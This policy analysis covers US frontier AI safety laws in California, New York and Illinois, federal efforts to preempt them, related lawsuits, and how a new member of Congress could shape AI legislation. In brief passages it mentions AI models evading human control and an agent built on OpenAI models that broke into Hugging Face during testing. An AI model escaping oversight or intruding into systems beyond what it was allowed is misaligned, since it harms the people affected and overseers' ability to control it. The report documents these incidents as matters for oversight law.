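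Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that her signature depended on an agreement with lawmakers to amend the bill. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled closely on SB 53.

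The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases without replacing it. They also cut maximum fines by 90 percent for both first and repeat violations. For a first violation, the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, or from 2 percent to 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The original law was due to take effect in March 2026, 90 days after it became law, and the amendments moved that to January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that earlier drafts had third-party audits and whistleblower protections, which the final law lacks.

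For safety advocates, the ban is the biggest loss. It was the only provision under which the attorney general could have argued that a company should not have released a model at all. Under the amended law, a developer may release a model that its own tests rate as dangerous if its framework allows this and it publishes a summary of the results. If the developer promises in its framework not to release such a model, releasing it breaks the law, but the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. The ban would have been hard to enforce because a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Courts often do that in negligence cases, but rarely for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

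The rewrite did strengthen New York's law in some ways. The version the State Senate passed covered harm from weapons and from crimes committed by a model. The new definition adds harm from a model that evades human control and lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people. The Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will house the new enforcement office and bill developers for its costs. The office can also write rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls "broad".

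*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, removing safety and liability provisions. Newsom had already vetoed Wiener's more demanding SB 1047. In both states, the law that the governor would sign requires disclosure but does not directly control releases.

### Newer laws in California and Connecticut

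In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent audits that can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. As CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them, the laws build a supply of qualified auditors but don't require each frontier developer to hire one every year.

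Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts but much less so for frontier AI. If California writes credible standards before 2028, Illinois auditors could adopt them. Otherwise, developers and the auditors they hire will largely decide what an audit involves.

Connecticut's SB 5, also from 2026, is a broader AI law and doesn't count as a fourth frontier safety law on Trahan's list.

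### What the laws have done so far

Only California's law has been in force long enough to judge, and the public can't see much of what it has produced. Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and whistleblower reports are all exempt from the state's Public Records Act. The legislature exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

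As a result, outsiders can't request the incident reports that companies filed in 2026, including any about AI agents that got out of control. They would learn of an incident only if the company disclosed it or an official passed it on. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce a similar one on whistleblowers.

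Those reports will be hard to interpret. If the first one lists no incidents, that may mean that nothing serious happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they failed to report. Adding up the incidents also removes details that would help distinguish these explanations. A high number would be more informative, but it might just reflect one cautious company reporting everything.

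The Office of Emergency Services may also have needed time to prepare. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, an undated guide for company lawyers, notes that the office had not yet released its reporting system and was directing companies to contact details on its website. SB 53 gives the office new work but no dedicated funding and no fees from developers, so the money has to come from the general state budget. New York and Illinois avoided this problem by charging the companies.

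Fines are easier to track than incident reports because the attorney general can collect them only through a civil suit. But a first year without suits would be weak evidence that companies had complied. The attorney general may have resolved problems informally, or may not have looked for any.

Frameworks and transparency reports are the most visible part of the record, since companies must publish them on their websites. Anyone can check whether a document exists and covers the ten topics. It is much harder to check whether the company keeps the promises in it, and California has no equivalent of the Illinois audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) stresses that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Other states and Congress will look at this record when they decide what to copy.

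### Do the laws only write down what companies already do?

The legislatures concede part of this objection. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both include a finding that major developers already create, use and publish frontier AI frameworks as industry practice. A defence of the original RAISE Act, quoted in an IAPP article, goes further: "We're holding them to even less than what they promised but establishing some baselines." Amendments later weakened the bill.

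For a developer that already publishes a detailed framework and a system card, the publication duties probably change little. Not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information, according to the finding, and the laws matter more for those that don't. The laws also limit backsliding, since a company that stops publishing its test results under commercial pressure now risks a fine in California as well as damage to its reputation.

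The more important change is that a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to strengthen security before training a more capable model, breaking that promise is illegal, whereas a developer could break a voluntary promise without legal penalty. Duties to report incidents within a fixed time and to send the state regular summaries of internal risks also go beyond publishing a framework, the only existing practice the finding describes.

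But the company can change the promise. Suppose its framework says that it will not release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and its newest model does. Under SB 53, the company could revise the framework, publish the new version with a justification, and then release the model. The law would ensure that journalists, regulators and competitors could see what it had done, but whether this deterred the company would depend on how much it worried about their reactions.

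The laws also give company lawyers a reason to replace "we will" with "we may", because a precise commitment creates a legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids. New York counters this slightly by requiring large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. An advocacy group could check now whether the wording has become vaguer by comparing the frameworks that companies published before and after 2026.

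The objection is therefore about half right. These laws do little to raise the standards of the most careful developers, and they set no minimum level of safety. They do make it riskier for a developer to publish nothing, mislead the public or ignore a written commitment. Someone who thinks the main danger is a reckless or secretive developer should value these laws more than someone who expects even careful developers to fail.

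### The work left after passage

New York offers the most to advocates in 2027. Its new office may adopt rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. The act mentions, for example, information about what happened after an incident. Such rules don't need a vote in the legislature or a new deal with the governor over a bill, though the superintendent who runs the department answers to the governor. Companies will send lawyers to argue for light requirements. If nobody with technical knowledge argues the other side, the office will hear mostly from the firms it regulates.

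Illinois has to decide what a disclosure statement should contain and how much to charge developers, and it has a year to prepare for the first audits. The charge matters in both states because an office that underestimates its costs will be short of staff, even though it can bill some of the richest companies in the world.

California needs new legislation for most improvements. By January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions matter because a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss some dangerous models if companies learn to build them with less computing power. The legislature also said in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need a further law. The department can only recommend changes, so a legislator has to introduce a bill. Wiener will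 have just left for Washington, so this task will fall to whoever takes over his AI work in Sacramento. The definition of a critical safety incident would also benefit from an amendment, but it isn't among those the department must review.

All three laws also let companies follow federal rules in place of some state duties. If a federal law or guidance document has incident-reporting requirements roughly as strict as the state's, or stricter, officials can accept compliance with it instead. Illinois allows this for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require comparable independent audits. Because someone has to judge what counts as comparable, a lenient official could let a weak federal document replace a stronger state rule without any vote.

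Private groups can monitor compliance, but they can't sue for violations of the publication and reporting rules, so they have to persuade an attorney general to act on the problems they find. They can compare each version of a framework with the last, check that a new model came with the required summaries, and read the explanations that companies must give for most redactions. Members of the public in all three states can also report critical safety incidents, although officials don't have to review those reports as they do the companies' own.

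This work is probably cheap compared with passing a law or winning a House seat, because only a handful of companies are large frontier developers and their frameworks are public. It is also dull, and it gives donors no visible achievement, such as a new law, to point to. But a fine of up to $1 million won't deter companies that believe no one is checking, so some of the value of the laws already passed depends on this work.

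## Can the federal government cancel those state laws?

Congress can cancel them by passing a statute. The president can't do it alone, but he can sue states, threaten their grants and direct federal agencies to act against their laws. Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried most of these methods since May 2025. By the end of November 2026, they had not cancelled any state AI law. But Colorado had rewritten an AI law while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and a federal appeals court had put a Minnesota AI law on hold.

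### Two attempts in Congress

Congress came closest to cancelling state AI laws on its first attempt. On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass that year's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. A budget bill can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes, but the Senate limits such bills to taxes and spending, so a plain ban on state laws would not qualify. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on broadband money, so that a state could take the money or regulate AI but not both.

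Republicans who wanted to protect their states' internet grants resisted this, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played a key role in defeating the plan, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

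That vote, which opponents of preemption often cite, is weaker evidence of opposition than it looks. Cruz had wanted the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn failed, so the 99 include at least one supporter. The House vote is also a poor measure of support, because members were voting on an entire budget. The episode does suggest that a blanket ban on state laws, with no federal rules to replace them, divides Republicans too much to pass.

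In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Axios reports that the ideas ranged from a limited override to a federal version of California's law. The leaders of the armed services committees in both chambers were wary of putting any of them in the bill. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, sided with the states, and Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged their fellow Democrats to oppose a defence bill that contained a moratorium. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that on 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. The final bill did not include it.

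### What Trump ordered instead

Nine days after Scalise spoke, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials several jobs:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only work is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and deny the states on it some of the remaining money in a broadband programme called BEAD.
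- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.

None of this repeals a state law. An executive order is an instruction to people who work for the president, and state officials don't work for him. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. A president's order can bind the states if Congress has authorized it, but this one cites no statute that lets him override state AI laws. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside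 their own procedural rules.

Alan Butler of EPIC, the privacy group, made the same objection within days of the signing, writing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Scott Wiener had already said of a leaked draft that Trump couldn't cancel state laws by "royal edict". Even Neil Chilson, who supports light regulation and leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said that preemption authority ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

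The order's text doesn't really contradict this. It directs officials to follow applicable law and to draft a bill for Congress. The administration answers critics like Butler by saying that state laws are already doing damage and that it has to curb the worst of them until Congress sets a national standard. According to the order, fifty sets of rules are hard on startups, some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and some regulate business outside their borders.

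### Lawsuits, grants and agencies

To stop a state law in court, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it is unlawful. The order suggests several arguments, some much stronger than others.

One argument is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. Courts read the Constitution as barring states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening trade between states too heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, so this argument looks weak against it. The claim that state laws clash with existing federal regulations looks even weaker, because there are hardly any federal regulations on frontier AI.

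A free-speech challenge is a more serious threat to the frontier laws. The order directs the commerce secretary to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Disclosure is most of what California, New York and Illinois require. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A safety plan, by contrast, mostly concerns how a company tests and secures its product, and courts are more lenient when a state requires businesses to disclose facts. A developer could still argue that its estimate of catastrophic risk is an opinion rather than a fact.

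The threat to grants is more useful for pressuring states because it doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. The order reaches only the "non-deployment" part of BEAD's $42.5 billion, meaning money for purposes other than building networks. States could sue, arguing that Congress sets the conditions on federal grants and never authorised this one. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios that Congress had "explicitly rejected" tying broadband money to AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order.

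The clause on other grants could matter more than the one on broadband. Agencies may make a grant conditional on the state signing a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasts. The law would stay on the books, and the legislature might never vote on suspending it.

Officials have been slow to carry all this out. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but in May, two months after the deadline, the Commerce Department's list was still stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. That delay also holds up the FCC, whose deadline runs from the list's publication. In June, an Associated Press story carried by Fox 32 Chicago, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state. It also found no sign of court action, although the Justice Department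 had by then joined xAI's case in Colorado.

Advocates of frontier laws should probably watch the FCC more closely than the FTC, because an FCC reporting standard that overrides conflicting state rules would target what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. But the FCC regulates communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, and it isn't clear that Congress has given it any power over AI models. An agency's rule can displace state law only if the agency had the authority to make it.

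### The White House goes back to Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page, non-binding framework for the legislation that the order had called for. It would let states keep using general laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers, and decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI. But it also recommends that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

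That would override the frontier laws. A state could prosecute a person who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not require the chatbot's developer to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe, or penalise the developer for what other people illegally do with its models. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Yeshiva University, told the Associated Press that such a federal law could also override parts of the AI code in Republican-led Texas.

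House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the framework. They and the White House hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills that might attract Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that the framework lacked strong accountability for AI companies. By the end of November, Congress had not turned the framework into law. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan at least offered federal rules in return for its three-year freeze.

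Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, so December 2026 is Republicans' last chance to attach preemption to a must-pass bill. The proposals that Lau and colleagues describe for this year's defence bill concern chip exports, not state AI laws. Negotiators can still add preemption late, but they would need votes from Senate Democrats, who have little reason to hurry.

### The FTC's theory of deception

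On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give users what they ask for, so customers expect accurate answers. A company that secretly trains its model to serve some other purpose, such as an ideological one, deceives them. Deception breaks federal law even when a state requires it. A state law that requires such deception therefore conflicts with federal law, which overrides it.

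Ordinary mistakes don't count as deception under this theory, and neither does steering that the company discloses clearly. A sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough disclosure. The FTC (2026) used Colorado as its example, saying the state's AI law "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output.

EPIC (2026) replied in comments on 31 July that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law and hadn't shown why obeying a consumer protection law would deceive anyone. The first objection doesn't fully address the FTC's position. The FTC accepts that the FTC Act contains no express preemption clause but claims that the act's ban on deception overrides conflicting state laws by implication. If that is correct, the act itself overrides those laws, and the policy statement only describes that effect.

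The second objection seems stronger. If a company can obey Colorado's law and tell its customers that it has done so, it can obey both governments. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC could instead argue that state laws obstruct the federal purpose by pushing companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. A judge would have to decide, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

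The document is also weak. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a note by the law firm BCLP. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was also still calling this one a proposal. It could make companies nervous anyway, because the FTC can investigate them while the legal theory remains untested.

The theory has little bearing on the frontier laws. SB 53 doesn't prescribe what a model should say. Suppose a user asks for help making a pathogen and the model refuses because the developer's safety plan requires it to. The restriction isn't hidden from the user, because the plan is on the company's website. If anything, a law that makes developers publish how they restrict their models reduces the kind of secrecy that worries the FTC.

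### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, from 2024, required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. Developers would have had to disclose how they test for bias, and companies using the systems to assess the systems' effects every year. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

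xAI sued on 9 April. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the company argued that it would have to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's views on fairness, which would violate the First Amendment. It also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

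The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with a different argument. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, it said the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies guard against unintended discriminatory effects while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's civil rights division, called this its first constitutional challenge in an AI case, Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle* reported.

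The state replaced the original law before any judge ruled on those arguments against it. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits may have helped weaken Colorado's law, but Governor Polis might well have got a weaker law without xAI or the Justice Department. He already wanted one, having signed the 2024 law reluctantly and worried ever since that it would drive technology companies away. He also faced a deadline, because Colorado's legislature finishes its regular session in the first half of May. Anyone who wanted to change the law before 30 June had to do it by then or call a special session.

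The rewrite did not satisfy the federal government either. In its July proposal, the FTC also attacks the revised law, saying it may still hold AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers. A state may therefore face a federal challenge even after weakening its law to avoid one.

### A court stops a law in Minnesota

Minnesota didn't back down from its law, HF 1606, which bars the owners of websites and software from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. The state Senate passed it unanimously, and only one House member voted no. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI says they would be liable even for images they didn't know about or intend.

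xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, again citing free speech. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. As Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, explains, the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that it went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

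District judge Donovan Frank let the law stand in early September. He found that the public interest strongly favoured the state and that xAI had waited too long and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals. The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

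That order is a defeat for a state AI law, but the court has not said that the law is unconstitutional or that federal law preempts it. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passes a statute.

The case also shows that the order's exceptions give state laws little protection. Trump's order exempts child safety laws only from the bill that his advisers were to draft for Congress, not from the section that creates the litigation task force. The White House had said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children, but the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to HF 1606, which Minnesota defends partly as a response to child sexual abuse material.

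### Can pressure weaken a law without a win in court?

Federal threats can probably stop or weaken state laws, but mainly in states where someone with the power to block or change the law already has doubts about it. Polis had doubts in Colorado. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's frontier bill died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter to the chamber's Republican leader. A federal threat gives such people a respectable public reason to do what they were already considering.

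The threats seem to have had much less effect where the main officials support a law. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order. She insisted on weakening it, but she was negotiating changes before the order came out. Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws five months later, with almost no opposition. Its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data privacy, said that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

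That count doesn't show how many bills legislators weakened or never wrote because of the order. The Associated Press found that lawmakers had stepped back from broader regulation, including attempts to hold developers accountable for biased systems, but it attributed this to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier bills. Advocates therefore have reason to find out what the governor thinks before worrying about the Justice Department.

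### What makes a state law more or less exposed

The greatest danger to state laws is still a federal statute with a clear preemption clause. Careful drafting can't protect a state law from such a statute. Advocates can protect state laws only by blocking a ceiling or moratorium in Congress or by getting a savings clause into the bill.

Drafting matters much more in court. A state takes a larger risk when it regulates what a model may say or show, because companies can then invoke free speech, as xAI did in Colorado and Minnesota. The frontier laws avoid most of that risk by regulating what developers do and report. Their requirement to publish risk assessments is probably more open to a First Amendment challenge than their requirement to report incidents privately to state officials. A state can limit the damage by asking for facts, such as which tests a company ran and the results, and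 by writing each duty so that it survives if a court strikes down another.

The similarity of the state laws also helps protect them from legal challenge. California, New York and Illinois define frontier developers and catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, which makes it harder for a company to show that the laws are unworkable together. Illinois's audit requirement weakens that defence slightly, and the defence would weaken further if other states required audits to different standards. Substantive federal regulation could make all three laws vulnerable by creating conflicts with federal law that don't exist now.

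A state attorney general also has to defend the law in court, and one who dislikes it may defend it badly or settle. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Advocacy groups can file briefs and supply technical experts, which costs far less than a House race, but they usually can't take over the case.

Laws are easier to change before they take effect, because no company has spent money on complying and no official has used them. Opponents of the Illinois audit requirement, for example, have all of 2027, including a full legislative session, to ask legislators to weaken it before it takes effect.

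## What can one member of Congress do through committees and bill drafting?

A few dozen people, nearly all of them on the committees that handle the bill, will write most of any federal AI law and decide whether it overrides stricter state laws. Scott Wiener has written more AI-safety law than almost any of his new colleagues, but a new House member's influence depends heavily on which committees his party assigns him to.

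### Getting a seat

Each party fills its own committee seats. Among House Democrats, a steering committee dominated by the leadership recommends names, the whole caucus approves them, and the House votes on the lists after it convenes on 3 January. The steering committee considers seniority, region and expertise, and members lobby it hard. Most representatives sit on two permanent committees. Democrats treat five committees as so powerful that a member who sits on one normally sits on no other, and first-term members rarely get a seat on them. The two that matter most for AI are Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the regulation of business, and Appropriations, which writes the annual spending bills.

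The size of the Democrats' victory slightly improves a newcomer's chance of getting a seat on Energy and Commerce. Republicans now hold 30 of the committee's 54 seats and Democrats hold 24. If the new House keeps the committee at that size and divides the seats in proportion to party strength, Democrats will have about 32. But many Democrats who want those extra seats have waited longer than Wiener.

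Wiener has said he would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats form one (Newsroom America, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*, 2026). Pho (2026) cautions in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that writing the first state AI-safety law "doesn't guarantee the freshman power over AI in Congress".

### Which committees handle AI

Committee jurisdiction means the subjects on which a committee may hold hearings and amend bills. No House committee has AI to itself.

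| House committee | What it covers | Recent AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce, consumer protection, communications | The FRONTIER Act |
| Science, Space, and Technology | Research and technical standards | The FRONTIER Act, as second committee |
| Homeland Security | The Department of Homeland Security | The AI Kill Switch Act |
| Foreign Affairs | Export controls | Release of records on chip licences for China |
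| Armed Services | The military and the annual defence bill | Proposed limits on chip exports |
| Judiciary | Courts, civil liability, copyright | Would receive notice of emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act |
| Appropriations | Annual spending | The budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The House parliamentarian, acting for the Speaker, sends each bill to the committees whose subjects it touches. A drafter can influence that choice through the agency the bill empowers. The FRONTIER Act gives its new powers to the Commerce Department, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act gives a shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, and it is in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill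 Switch Bill* (2026). A member can therefore write a bill around an agency that a friendly chair oversees. A bill that gives powers to several agencies may need the cooperation of several chairs.

### Hearings, amendments, money and subpoenas

At a hearing, each committee member normally gets five minutes to question witnesses, which is enough to put one useful fact on the record. For example, a member who knows SB 53 well could ask a developer's chief executive how many incident reports the company filed in California in 2026. California keeps those reports confidential, but Congress can still ask the company about them.

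A member can do more in markup, because anyone on the committee can propose amendments, and a well-prepared member can fix a flaw that others have missed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, lets the official who runs the scheme raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. An amendment of a few words would let the official lower the threshold too.

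Lieu's bill has a gap too, and might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the bill, companies would report only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and only for systems they offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released.

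Only members of a committee can offer amendments there. Other representatives have to persuade a committee member to offer the amendment for them, or ask the Rules Committee, which the Speaker effectively controls, to allow a vote on the House floor. A representative with a good draft and a cooperative colleague on the committee can still get language into a bill, though the colleague may then give it up in negotiations.

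A junior member can also influence annual spending bills. Members who don't sit on the Appropriations Committee can send it requests, some of which end up in the bill or its accompanying instructions. For AI safety the sums are small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation receives $15 million a year (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions no money, although the bill creates an under secretary of commerce to write rules, license assessors and receive incident reports. A member who persuaded appropriators to add $20 million a year to the centre's budget would more than double it.

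Congress can also forbid an agency from spending money on a particular purpose. One sentence in a spending bill could stop the Justice Department from using that year's funds to challenge state AI laws. Trump would oppose the restriction, but he might accept it as part of a larger deal to keep the government open.

Democrats will gain the power to subpoena documents and witnesses on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). In practice, committee chairs control most subpoenas, and even senior members of the minority have little say. In November Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chair had left the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel.

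Junior members mostly write letters. Hendrix and Jackson list one from Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats to 12 technology companies that work for the Department of Homeland Security, and another in which 25 incoming House members supported demands that Google provide information about AI in schools. A company can ignore such letters, but doing so is riskier when the writers' party controls the committees. According to Lau and colleagues, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is already on the Democrats' oversight agenda, so a member who knows what to ask for should find committee chairs willing to listen.

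### How much a junior member usually achieves

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman built the legislative effectiveness score, the best-known measure of what members get done. Their book *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014) covers the House from 1973 to 2008. They follow every bill a member sponsors through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the House, and enactment. At each stage it reaches, a commemorative bill, such as one that renames a post office, counts 1 point, an ordinary substantive bill 5, and a major one 10.

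At each stage, they divide the member's points by the points of the whole House. They add up the five shares and multiply by the number of members divided by five, so that the average score is 1:

score = (435 ÷ 5) × sum over the five stages of (member's points ÷ all members' points)

This scoring method rewards progress heavily because few bills get far. Suppose all the bills introduced in one Congress are worth 50,000 points in total, and those that become law are worth 1,000 in total. Introducing one ordinary bill adds 87 × 5 ÷ 50,000, or less than 0.01, to the sponsor's score. If the bill becomes law, the final stage alone adds 87 × 5 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.44.

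Volden and Wiseman found that members of the majority party score much higher than members of the minority, and that committee chairs score highest by a wide margin. First-term members tend to score below average, so the published rankings also compare each member with others of similar seniority and position. Wiener will start with the advantages of being in the majority and having served in California's legislature, which has full-time members and a large staff and is among the most professional in the country. Volden and Wiseman found that experience in a state legislature helps more when the legislature is a professional one.

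Most bills fail, no matter who sponsors them. Members of the House and Senate introduced roughly 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and 274 became law, less than 2 percent. The House numbers its bills in order, so the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was its 9,925th in under nineteen months. The percentage understates what members achieve, because Congress often passes the text of one bill as part of another. The original score did not count text passed this way, though a newer version does.

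Research by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler of the University of Chicago suggests that a seat on a prized committee helps a member little unless it comes with a chair, though many members fight for one. *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016) tracked federal spending in the same legislators' districts as they gained and lost committee positions, so that differences in talent between members wouldn't distort the result. Joining Appropriations or another prized committee brought in little or no extra money on average. The members who did get more were the "cardinals", who chair the Appropriations subcommittees. Berry and Fowler's 2018 paper on committees and legislative influence found a similar pattern for bills, with large gains for chairs and small ones for ordinary members.

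These findings make it less likely that one AI-safety ally could redirect $1 billion of federal spending, as Eric Neyman hopes. That is more than sixty times the current budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and most members seeking money have more seniority than a freshman. But Berry and Fowler measured spending in members' own districts, and every other member competes for that money. Fewer members are trying to fund AI testing, so a freshman may do better there than their results suggest.

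The research also doesn't count some of the work that matters most to AI-safety advocates, such as persuading a committee to delete a preemption clause or fixing a definition in somebody else's bill. The number of laws a freshman sponsors is therefore a poor measure of a member whose main value may be in reading other people's drafts.

### One clause in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act shows how much can depend on such reading. The three-year ban in the June draft covered state rules "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft defined development as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. That would include safety testing and the choice of training data.

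Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call observed that the draft didn't distinguish between federalizing these laws and preempting them. The office also said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks.

Members of both parties objected to the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, DLA Piper reports. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors reworked the draft over seven weeks and narrowed its preemption, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the new version on 23 July.

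On substance, the July bill goes further than any of the three state laws. It has three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
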